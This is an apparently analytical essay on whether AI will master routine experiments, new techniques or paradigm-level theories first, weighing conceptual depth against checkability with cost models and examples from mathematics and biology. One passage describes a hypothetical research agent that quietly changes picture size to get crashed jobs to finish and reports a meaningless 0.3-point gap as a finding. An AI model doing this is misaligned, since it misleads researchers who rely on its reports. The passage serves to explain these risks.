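# Which Tiers of Scientific Contribution Will AI Reach First?

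## Routine experiments, new techniques and new theories: how the tiers are defined

Scientific work ranges from routine experiments, through the invention of techniques, to theories that change the questions researchers across a whole field ask. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of this work, and an obvious guess is that they will master it in that order, with the great theories coming last or never. Whether the guess is right affects how fast research can go and how well people can oversee it. If AI runs the experiments but people still have to supply the ideas, research can go only as fast as people produce them. If AI supplies the ideas as well, the pace depends on the laboratories and the people who check the results. Oversight is also harder for a new theory than for a standard assay, because a supervisor can compare the assay with its protocol but has no protocol for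 the theory. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a paper on scientific judgement, warns that AI may speed up discovery beyond researchers' ability to understand it, audit it and assign responsibility for it.

### Three tests

Routine experiments make up the lowest tier. A routine experiment uses known methods, and someone has fixed the question, the procedure and what would count as an answer before the work starts. Examples include replications of earlier studies, standard assays and parameter sweeps (repeating an experiment or simulation with one setting changed each time). An experiment with a routine method can still produce an important result. In 2020 a British clinical trial called RECOVERY found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among the sickest Covid-19 patients. The question was simple and randomised trials were decades old, but the result changed treatment in hospitals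 around the world.

Technique invention is the middle tier. Work belongs here if it produces a method that others can reuse on further problems, such as an algorithm, an instrument, a laboratory procedure or a style of proof. Even a clever trick does not qualify if it works only once.

The tiers can overlap. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) distinguishes problems that need a "witness" (a single object that settles the matter, such as a counterexample) from problems that need a new organising theory, and classes much of AI's mathematical output as witnesses. One example is a faster matrix multiplication algorithm found by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding better programs. The algorithm is a witness because it shows that a faster method exists, but it is also a technique because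 people can use it to multiply matrices.

The top tier is paradigm-level theory, meaning work that changes a field's basic concepts and the questions its researchers ask. Gangloff gives the example of Évariste Galois. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can still be solved that way, but no list of examples could explain which ones. Galois assigned each equation a group, a certain collection of ways to shuffle its solutions, and showed that a formula exists exactly when the group has a particular structure. This answered the original question and gave mathematicians a new kind of object to study for its own sake.

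Work that passes more than one test belongs to the highest tier it qualifies for. Galois's groups, for example, count as a new theory even though they are also a very useful technique. The tests take different amounts of time to apply. A competent reader can usually recognise a routine experiment on the day the paper comes out. It becomes clear whether a method is reusable once other people have tried to reuse it, and it may take decades to see whether a field has changed its questions.

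### An example from genetics

Sickle-cell disease provides an example of each tier. Testing whether a patient carries the variant that causes the disease is a routine experiment, because the protocol and the possible answers are already known. The variant is a single changed letter in the gene for one of the proteins in haemoglobin. To test for it, a technician takes a blood sample, makes many copies of the relevant stretch of DNA and reads the letter.

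The copying step usually relies on the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, which Kary Mullis devised in 1983 at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company. Heat separates the two strands of the DNA. As the mixture cools, short pieces of DNA called primers stick to either end of the stretch to be copied, and an enzyme then builds a matching strand for each original. At best every cycle doubles the number of copies, so thirty cycles turn one molecule into about a billion. Mullis's colleagues first published the method in 1985 as part of a test for the sickle-cell mutation, but it isn't specific to that mutation, and forensic scientists, virologists and archaeologists soon took it up. PCR is a very clear case of a new technique rather than a new theory, because it did not change anybody's idea of what a gene is.

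Natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace put forward in 1858, did change the ideas. It explains why such a harmful variant is common. A person with only one copy has some protection against malaria, so in malarial regions carriers left more descendants. Naturalists who might once have asked where a species fitted in the plan of creation came to ask what advantage a trait gave and how parents passed it on. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), an essay on AI-driven science, lists Darwin's theory with Newton's laws and Einstein's relativity, and observes that in such cases the data often existed before the theory. Acceptance was slow here as well, and many biologists doubted until the 1930s that selection was the main cause of evolution.

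### Kuhn's distinction, and what falls between

The test for the top tier comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists spend most of their careers on "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared paradigm (a stock of concepts, standards and model solutions). Some results do not fit the paradigm. If enough of these anomalies accumulate, the field may fall into crisis, and a revolution then replaces the old paradigm with a new one. Scientists on either side of a revolution can disagree about which problems deserve attention and can mean different things by the same word, as Kuhn argued Newton and Einstein did with "mass".

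Most major advances fall somewhere between Kuhn's normal science and his revolutions. PCR overthrew no theory, but "puzzle-solving" understates its importance. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected in 1970 that concepts change constantly in small steps, and that Kuhn had treated a difference of degree as a difference of kind. Kuhn had already softened his position in a 1969 postscript, where he allowed that a revolution can be a small change within a community of perhaps two dozen specialists. Whether a theory belongs in the top tier therefore depends on the size of the field being considered, and anyone who credits an AI with a paradigm-level theory has to say which field's paradigm it changed.

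Having a middle tier helps with PCR, but the double helix, which is also on the list in *The Industrialization of Research*, is still awkward to classify. James Watson and Francis Crick had a set question, the structure of DNA, and they worked on it with scale models and X-ray photographs. Both were familiar tools, and the work produced no new method. But their answer changed what biologists asked next, beginning with how a sequence of bases could specify a protein. On the three tests, the work's methods look routine, yet it belongs in the top tier without qualifying for the middle one. The tiers therefore rank contributions by their effects. A contribution in one tier doesn't have to build on the tier below, and the definitions don't require AI to reach the tiers in order.

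### Why one ladder is not enough

Several authors have each proposed a single scale for AI in science. The one in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) runs from Level 0, where humans do everything, to Level 5, the "Pioneer". The levels in between depend partly on how much supervision a system needs and partly on whether it performs like a master's student or a professor. A Pioneer must be fully autonomous, better than humans and the source of groundbreaking innovations. A landmark result that a mathematician and a language model found together is hard to place on this scale, because it is too important for the middle levels but the human did too much for it to count as Level 5.

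Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, avoid the problem with two separate axes. They work at Google DeepMind, where they built an AI agent for mathematics called Aletheia. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as web search or a programming environment along the way.) Their first axis measures autonomy in three grades:

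- **H, primarily human.** People produce the core mathematics. The AI helps with things like literature searches, or routine proofs that the authors could have written themselves.
- **C, collaboration.** Both sides contribute something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous.** The AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention, although people may pose the question and write up the paper.

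If an AI only prompts a mathematician to think of the key idea, the result gets an H, even if the research would never have happened without the AI. The other axis measures the result's significance, regardless of who or what produced it.

| Level | Significance | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad contest or a doctoral student's exercise |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper |
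| 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing |
| 3 | Major advance | Published in one of the five top general mathematics journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Of importance and influence for a generation |

A label such as A2 or C4 then gives both facts. Feng and colleagues, whose own results stop at Level 2, deliberately made that level broad. It covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to very influential ones, because they saw no other way to avoid disputes over how to rank human work. Two A2 papers may therefore have little in common. The criterion for Level 3 also has no obvious counterpart in sciences without an agreed top five journals. The significance axis does not measure tier, either. Although the dexamethasone trial was a routine experiment, it would score high on significance, and a new laboratory technique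 that only three people ever use would score low.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives a finer, six-level scale of autonomy for laboratory science. At Level 0, AI is an ordinary computational tool. A Level 1 system carries out one bounded task, and a Level 2 system links several tasks while people keep intervening. A Level 3 system picks experiments, runs them, analyses the results and updates its model in a closed loop, within a question and a range of experiments that humans have set. A Level 4 system carries out a whole research programme in a broad domain, including subsidiary questions of its own. A Level 5 system decides which problems are important.

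Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale grades individual results, while King's grades systems. A result can earn Feng and colleagues' grade A whether the AI found the question or a person supplied it, but King puts these cases at different levels. King insists that autonomy be reported separately from significance and reliability, because a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and a Level 5 system may produce rubbish. Yet King's description of Level 5 includes creating new concepts and experimental methods, so the top of the scale describes the kind of contribution as well as the degree of autonomy.

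The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, has five levels, L0 to L4, which depend largely on who verifies the work. Systems now exist that go from an idea through code and experiments to a finished manuscript, but the survey places them at L2 as long as people must judge whether the output is valid and new. It treats L3 as a frontier that current systems are approaching. King's Level 3, by contrast, fits self-driving laboratories that already choose and run their own experiments in a narrow domain.

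*AI for Science*, an editorial by Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses a different set of labels, describing Keplerian, Edisonian and Einsteinian AI as "evolutionary tiers" of capability. Johannes Kepler found laws in Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, Thomas Edison tried one material after another until a lamp filament lasted, and Albert Einstein rebuilt the concepts of space and time. These labels sort contributions by kind rather than by autonomy, but they match the three tiers only loosely. Edison and Einstein correspond well enough to technique invention and paradigm-level theory, but finding an unknown law in a table of numbers is much more than a routine experiment.

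The word "evolutionary" also implies an order, and in physics AI has so far developed in the reverse order. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that early programs such as BACON extracted explicit equations from data, much as Kepler did, whereas newer neural networks such as GNoME predict accurately but produce no explicit laws. BACON, which dates from before 1990, only rediscovered known laws, but finding explicit laws is still an unexpected first step in an evolutionary sequence.

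### What it means to reach a tier

A claim that AI has "reached" a tier can mean at least three things, and much of the public argument comes from mixing them up. Tao (2026) illustrates this in *Mathematics in the age of AI* with a deliberately vague template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks with some rate of success. Two people who fill in each "some" differently can appear to disagree even when their claims are compatible.

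The weakest claim is that there has been a first instance, meaning that one system did this kind of work once. A first instance can come long before any system does the work reliably. For example, King, who led the project that built Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and testing them in physical experiments. The main paper on Adam appeared in 2009, and seventeen years later King still judged that no system had the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate scientist.

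Reliable performance is a stronger claim, and supporting it requires counting failures. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Tao complains that most evidence about AI in mathematics was not gathered this way, because people announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts were made or how much humans helped. Tao names one exception, First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. Its second batch had ten problems, and expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of them. That is impressive, but a problem counted as solved if any of four AI systems solved it, so the result overstates what a user of a single system could expect. Feng and colleagues published a much less favorable result, in which only 13 of 200 gradable answers to open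 problems addressed the question as intended.

Another criterion is performance without human steering, but this leaves open who chose the question. In February 2026 Feng and colleagues graded one of their papers A because people had only posed the questions and handled the exposition. Two months later *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) stated that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, apart from computational searches through a space fixed in advance. Results from the following autumn have made that summary of the field out of date, but the disagreement was partly about standards. One notion of autonomy in the later paper is an AI that makes discoveries it finds interesting itself. An agent answering a list of human questions does not meet that standard, however good its answers are.

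Any comparison between tiers has to use the same meaning of "reach" for each. Comparing the first time AI produces a new technique with the point at which it runs assays reliably would prove little, since a single success is easier to achieve than reliability and may well come first for that reason alone.

### Why a famous solution does not settle the tier

Mathematicians have long treated the solution of a famous problem as a sign of deeper progress, with good reason. As Tao notes, the goals of mathematics used to advance together: mathematicians typically solved a hard problem only after somebody had developed a new technique, which they then applied to other problems. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s followed this pattern. The theorem itself has few uses, but number theorists have been extending the methods of the proof ever since.

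The pattern was never a law. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken settled the four-colour problem, which is about how many colours a map needs, largely by taking methods that earlier mathematicians had developed and pushing them through well over a thousand cases by computer. The problem was famous and most of the tools were old. (One could argue that the lasting contribution was the precedent of a proof by computer, which would make it a technique after all.)

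The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, shows how poorly a result's fame can now match its tier. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify that every step follows from the ones before. A small program called the kernel does the verifying, and because any program may have bugs, users also run the proof through independent checkers, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the result within a day on four grounds: Lean's version of the hypothesis is the right one, the code compiles, its final theorem is exactly that version, and several checkers accept the proof.

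So the theorem is true and the proof is correct, but none of the four grounds bears on whether the proof contains a new idea. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code and that Alpöge published no readable paper alongside it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). On the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the autonomy grade is probably a C, since Alpöge describes working with Claude and being far outpaced near the end. The problem is undoubtedly important, but the tier of the contribution is still open.

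There is some reason to suspect that AI proofs rely on old techniques. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI proofs with human ones and found that AI tends to build long chains of logic from foundational results, where a human would cite a later and more powerful theorem. But this is only a tendency, and the long chain in any particular proof might include a new lemma.

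The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that an argument which gives people no insight should not count as a proof. That seems too strong, given that the theorem is no longer in doubt. But their complaint does count against calling the proof a new technique, because mathematicians can hardly reuse a method they cannot find. Other AI systems might be able to reuse it, since later programs can import a Lean library, and a model could build on its lemmas without any human having understood them. Historians of science have never had to decide whether that would count as reuse by "others". For human readers, the tier will become clear only once someone has done the slow work that Tao calls canonicalization, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

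## What could determine the order of arrival

The definitions of the tiers don't imply an order, so if AI reaches them in a regular sequence, something else must explain it. One candidate is conceptual depth, or how far a piece of work departs from its field's existing ideas. On this hypothesis, proposing a theory requires an ability that running assays does not, and AI will acquire that ability late or not at all. If so, AI should master routine experiments first in every field, then techniques, then theories. A problem that needs a new concept should stay hard for AI even if anyone could check the solution in a minute.

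A rival hypothesis is that results arrive in order of checkability, meaning how cheaply, quickly and reliably people can test a proposed answer, regardless of the question's prestige. AI might prove a famous theorem years before it can run a routine feeding trial on cattle, because a computer can check a proof in hours and cattle take months to grow. Human science offers a possible precedent. In *Terence Tao*, a 2026 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked the mathematician why Darwin's *Origin of Species* came out 172 years after Newton's *Principia*, although natural selection seems the simpler idea. Patel suggested that the reason was that Newton could test gravity against the moon's orbit, while the evidence for selection was cumulative and lay in the past. Tao replied that persuasive writing mattered too. Darwin also needed geologists to establish first that the Earth was very old, so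 the precedent is weak evidence at best.

The third hypothesis is that general ability rises so fast that all the tiers arrive close together. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI should automate AI research early, because developers can measure whether a new training recipe gives a better model. Patel then expects this automated research to produce, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027, systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field. This second step depends much less on checkability than the first, although even a brilliant AI would still have to wait for slow experiments, such as those on cattle. In a debate hosted by Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that such a rapid rise yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Ege Erdil put it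 at around 20%.

### What a discovery costs

The checkability hypothesis is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose an AI works by generate and test, producing many candidate answers and keeping those that pass a check. Each candidate costs g to produce and v to check, and each has the same independent chance p of being right. On average it takes 1/p candidates to find a right one, just as it takes six throws of a die, on average, to get a six. Every candidate costs g + v, so:

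**expected cost of a discovery = (g + v) / p**

Suppose each candidate answer costs $1 to generate and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. If checking a candidate costs 1 cent, the discovery costs about $101,000 on average, which many university departments could afford. If checking costs $5,000, as a modest laboratory experiment might, the discovery costs about $500 million, even though the right answer is no harder to guess.

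Cheaper ideas help most where checking is already cheap. Free candidates would cut the first bill from $101,000 to $1,000, but take only $100,000 off the second. Tao told Patel that AI has driven the cost of generating ideas almost to zero, and that the bottleneck is now verifying and evaluating them. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of discovery through AI, similarly finds that when checking costs far more than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates people can check. The model also allows checking costs to grow faster than the length of a candidate. If they grow with the square of the length, a candidate twice as long costs four times as much to check.

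A more able system makes better guesses, which raises p. With candidates still at $1 each, the costs come out as follows:

| Chance that a candidate is right | Cost of a discovery if a check costs 1 cent | Cost of a discovery if a check costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $101,000 | $500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,010 | $5 million |
| 1 in 10 | $10 | $50,000 |

However good the guesses get, the discovery with expensive checks costs about 5,000 times as much as the other. But the delay between the two depends on how fast p rises. If p rose tenfold every year in both fields, the field with expensive checks would reach any given price about three years and eight months after the other. If p rose tenfold every month, the delay would be less than four months. Checkability can therefore matter without contradicting the third hypothesis, provided that ability grows fast enough to make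 the delays short. But even a system that always guessed right would need one check to convince anybody else, so a discovery that needs a ten-year clinical trial would still take at least ten years.

### When checks make mistakes

The formula assumes a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check passes every right candidate but also 1 in 1,000 of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, one is right on average, and about 100 wrong ones also pass. Only about 1% of the accepted results are right, even though the check catches 99.9% of errors. If f is the share of wrong candidates that pass, the share of accepted results that are right is p / (p + f(1 − p)). For half of the accepted results to be right, f has to be about as small as p.

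Astronomy has a famous example of a wrong candidate that passed its early tests. In the eighteenth century Johann Bode promoted a simple numerical rule for the planets' distances from the sun. Uranus fitted it, and so did Ceres, which was found in a gap where the rule predicted a planet. Then astronomers discovered Neptune, which was nowhere near the predicted distance. Tao points out that Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance to the length of its year, also rested on only six data points. Kepler's law has held up, but with so few planets, nobody could have known from the fit alone which rule to trust.

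A flawed check can still be very useful as a first filter. In the example above, a 1-cent check with these flaws would leave about 101 candidates for the $5,000 experiment instead of 100,000, cutting the cost of the whole search from $500 million to about $606,000. A decent computer simulation can therefore transform a laboratory science even though laboratory experiments are still needed. The saving depends on the filter keeping the right answer. If it threw out half of the right answers, the cost would roughly double.

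*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that the verdicts of AI judges cannot reliably establish that a scientific result is valid. It proposes that AI search for errors and experts check the ones it reports, because finding an error means searching a whole solution, whereas confirming an alleged error means looking at one place. This reduces the work of catching wrong results. It helps less with confirming right ones, since an AI's failure to find an error doesn't prove that there is none. Checking also has to be repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that every reader who wants to rely on a result has to reconstruct the argument.

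### How checks train better models

So far p has been fixed, but cheap checks also raise it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a check scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that score well. Checking a million attempts would cost $10,000 at 1 cent each and $5 billion at $5,000 each. Cheap checks therefore make each search cheaper and also make it more affordable to train the model to guess better.

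In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that how easily people can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He says it helps if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score ranks solutions rather than just passing or failing them. Packing eleven hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, a problem that AlphaEvolve worked on, has all five properties. A new diet has hardly any, since anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but testing whether that is healthy would take years.

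As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have set for it, and that most benchmarks are easy to check. This evidence is limited because, as Wei acknowledges, researchers rarely adopt benchmarks they can't score. The record therefore contains few uncheckable tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. Comparing fields is more informative. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, note that generating and scoring large numbers of candidates has improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

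Checkability can also change. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a good set of test cases for a program. Both take work to prepare but make every later check almost effortless. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explores ways to train models in domains that lack automatic checks. If such methods work well, the checkability hypothesis will still be true but will be less useful for predicting which fields AI reaches last.

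### The case that theory needs a different ability

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* that better answers will not add up to a scientific revolution. He was responding to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. His argument starts from his own experience as a top student who could predict the exam questions but became a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. Copernicus, by contrast, contradicted everything in what Wolf calls his training dataset when he proposed that the Earth moves around the sun.

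Wolf considers even the celebrated move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in a 2016 match, a good student's answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go. The equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be inventing the game. Wolf expected AI to produce unusually elegant proofs soon but did not count those as revolutions, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute the main argument. However, Wolf's secondary claim, that models had created no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, is now out of date. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture with tools from algebraic number theory that, according to *The Industrialization of Research*, nobody had thought to apply.

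One of Wolf's examples, CRISPR gene editing, is a technique and so does not belong in the top tier. Biologists knew CRISPR as a bacterial immune system until Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Wolf also says that models won't produce revolutions until developers find a way to reward them for questioning what they learned in training. If that is the obstacle, theories are late because nobody knows how to score a good question, which is the same explanation the checkability hypothesis gives.

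A stronger version of the argument is that language models lack a whole form of reasoning. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three forms: deduction, induction and abduction. If you know that all the beans in a bag are white and that a handful came from the bag, you can deduce that the handful is white. If you draw many handfuls and every bean is white, you can infer by induction that all the beans in the bag are white. Abduction is guessing an explanation for what you observe. If you find white beans on a table and know that the bag holds only white beans, you might guess that they came from the bag. Abduction is the riskiest of the three, and Peirce thought it was the only one that introduces new ideas.

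Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that AI is good at the first two and structurally incapable of the third, at least for new axioms. The paper's example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce, and much of the confirming evidence, such as the bending of starlight by the sun, came years after the theory. Deduction couldn't supply the axioms either, because it has to start from them. Einstein reached them by imagining a person in free fall, who would feel no gravity. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that a language model lacks comparable access to physical experience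 and that interactive simulated worlds might provide it.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, say that models only appear to reason abductively, because they generate text from learned associations and the text they learned from is full of explanations. The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) judges the ability to be at an early stage, but also finds no agreed definition of abduction in language models. Without one, it is hard to say what a model would have to do to show that it reasons abductively.

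### Could a leap be a search?

One reply to both Wolf and Zahavy is that a leap may be a search over a larger space of whole frameworks, not just answers within one. Kepler worked somewhat like this. He first tried to fit the planets' orbits between nested geometric solids, found that the theory was off by about 10%, and tried one idea after another for years until he found that ellipses matched Tycho Brahe's observations. Patel compares him to a language model run at a high temperature, which makes its output more random.

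Even giving up a basic belief can be a step in a search. If a theory rests on 30 assumptions, there are about a billion ways to keep some and drop the rest, but only 465 ways to drop one or two. A computer could go through 465 candidates in an afternoon if it had a quick check for each. The hard part is listing the assumptions, because the one that matters may be one that nobody has noticed making, such as the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Dropping that assumption also doesn't tell you what to replace it with.

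General relativity looks more like a search than Zahavy's conclusion suggests. Zahavy describes the years from 1913 to 1915 as a search, and grants that a modern model could plausibly have derived the theory from Einstein's physical assumptions. Einstein also had ways to check his equations. They had to agree with Newton's for weak gravity and match the measured drift of Mercury's orbit, which they did in November 1915. But in 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann had rejected nearly correct equations because they mistakenly believed that these disagreed with Newton's. Zahavy's argument still applies, but only to the first step, the idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent.

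That step may not need a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) gives the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, an idea that no physical sensation suggested. Balani and Panda say Planck was reacting to an absurd result of classical physics, which implied that a hot body gives off infinite energy. Many historians say instead that he already had a formula that fitted the latest measurements and was looking for assumptions that would produce it. If so, he was searching for an answer that he had a very good way to check. Balani and Panda still doubt that language models can make such leaps, because a computer uses no more energy to give a false answer than a true one, and so nothing forces the model to abandon a failing rule. They have not tested this idea, and a generate-and-test loop applies that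 pressure from outside the model by discarding whatever fails.

In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) describes a model that was given a figure from a paper on gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematics behind the figure was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map mass, and then verified the match. Farmer makes modest claims for this episode, since a single case can refute the claim that models are incapable of any abduction without a body but doesn't show that they are good at it.

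In a controlled test reported in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) gave fourteen models partial mathematical structures to complete. In the simplest puzzle, the missing piece is a set, and the natural default is a set with one element. Extra rules exclude that answer by requiring a set of at most three elements, with a symmetry that moves some of them but leaves at least one in place. The only solution is a set of three in which one element stays in place and the other two swap. On one family of puzzles, three commercial models gave the default in 106 of 108 trials without the extra rules, and the correct unusual answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. So these models can abandon a default when the rules exclude it, but the researchers supplied both the rules and the form of the answer. They say that proposing those is part of the larger question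 about Einstein's leap.

The reply therefore counts against the claim that models cannot leap at all, but it doesn't show that leaps are cheap. Depth can still matter by making p very small, if a model would almost never propose the best new frameworks. In the example where a check costs either 1 cent or $5,000, the expensive check raises the cost of a discovery about 5,000-fold. If moving from a technique to a theory cuts p by much more than 5,000-fold, depth will set the order of arrival, and if it cuts p by much less, checkability will.

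### When nobody can state the check in advance

The formula needs a value for v, which some theories don't have. Copernicus's sun-centered model predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. A search that kept whichever model fitted best would have discarded Copernicus's. His model was simpler, but no one could have known how much weight to give that until Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses and Newton explained why orbits are elliptical.

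Galois's work on groups was also recognized late. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, says that the academy of the time rejected Galois's papers, with some reason, since they were incoherent and the proof was incomplete. Mathematicians took about a century to agree on the idea's value, part of which lay in later physics and cryptography that no referee could have foreseen. In these cases v is undefined rather than just large, because it isn't yet clear what "right" would mean, and so p is undefined too.

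This can happen even where truth is easy to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, describes programs that propose thousands of mathematical inequalities and test them against a table of known objects. The programs can discard the false ones automatically, but people still have to decide which of the rest are interesting. Tao doubts that training can ever solve this completely, because whether an idea proves fruitful depends on what others later do with it. As a partial solution, he suggests looking for measurable traces of fruitfulness in data such as citations. This check would be noisy and arrive years late, and it could favor fashionable work.

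Some new theories avoid this problem. General relativity explained an known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so physicists could recognise its merits fairly quickly. The checkability hypothesis therefore splits the top tier. Theories with a sharp test could arrive early, perhaps before routine work in slow fields, while theories whose value lies in the questions they open would arrive last.

### Telling the hypotheses apart

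Deep work is usually harder to check than shallow work, so if AI produces theories last, that alone won't show whether the depth of the work or the difficulty of checking it caused the delay. Separating the two requires a comparison that varies one and holds the other constant.

| Observation | If depth sets the order | If checkability sets the order | If general ability rises very fast |
|---|---|---|---|
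| Formal proofs, all cheap to check, some needing new concepts | Those needing new concepts lag by years | Little lag | Short lag |
| Routine experiments, some quick to check and some slow | Little lag | Slow ones lag by years | Short lag, apart from waiting for results |
| A field acquires a much cheaper check | Routine work speeds up, theory does not | Everything the check covers speeds up | Little difference, since progress was coming anyway |
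| Training on checkable tasks only | Theories do not improve | Uncheckable tasks improve little | All tasks improve |

For the top tier, Wolf suggests testing a model on a discovery it cannot already know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. One way is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date (a historical-cutoff model) and see whether it can reach a later theory such as relativity. Success would count heavily against the depth hypothesis. It would be weaker evidence about checkability, because the examiners, unlike the scientists who first proposed the theory, already know that it turned out to be right.

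## Routine experiments: what AI systems carry out now

Routine experiments need no new ideas, so if AI is much better at the ones that give quick answers, that suggests its progress depends on how easily results can be checked rather than on conceptual depth. Experiments run on a computer often finish within hours, while those on living cells may take weeks, so comparing the two is a reasonable first test. Most of the evidence on computer experiments comes from machine learning, because people who build AI systems tend to try them on their own work.

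### How an agent runs an experiment

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes rules and software that turn an ordinary coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) into a research assistant for machine learning and mathematics. The researcher supplies a question, the data and tools, and notes on earlier attempts. The agent asks about anything unclear and drafts a plan. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent works alone for hours or days. The longest session lasted more than 20 hours.

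Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier learns better with smaller batches, a batch being the set of pictures it processes before each adjustment. The agent's work might go like this:

1. Plan: it chooses five batch sizes and three runs of each, with different random starting points, which makes 15 runs.
2. Write code: it adapts the training script so that the batch size varies and everything else stays the same.
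3. Run: it sends the jobs to a computing cluster and waits. The jobs with the largest batch crash because they need too much memory.
4. Read the results: batches of 64 pictures give an average accuracy of 91.5%, and batches of 256 give 91.2%.
5. Revise: it repairs the crashed jobs and adds runs where the results look promising.
6. Report: it writes up what it did and what it found.

The crash does little harm, because the agent sees an error message. The repair is riskier. If the agent makes the jobs fit by shrinking the pictures, they will finish without an error, but picture size will have changed along with batch size, so the comparison won't show the effect of batch size alone. The agent could also misread the difference between 91.5% and 91.2%. If runs with the same batch size differ by half a percentage point, a gap of 0.3 points means very little, but no error message will stop the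 agent from reporting it as a finding.

Zimmer and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes with rules. For example, the agent must change only one variable per experiment and do quick sanity checks before a full evaluation. Even so, they find that it may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail. It also can't guarantee that an idea is new, and the researcher must still check the results rigorously before relying on them.

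### Replication and engineering benchmarks

Four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 cover different parts of this loop. CORE-Bench, from Princeton University, tests whether an agent can run other people's code. The agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, and must get the program to work and answer questions about its output. The 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. PaperBench, from OpenAI, is harder because the agent gets only the paper and has to write the code itself. It uses 20 machine-learning papers, whose authors helped break the replications down into 8,316 small requirements. A language model grades the agent's work against these requirements.

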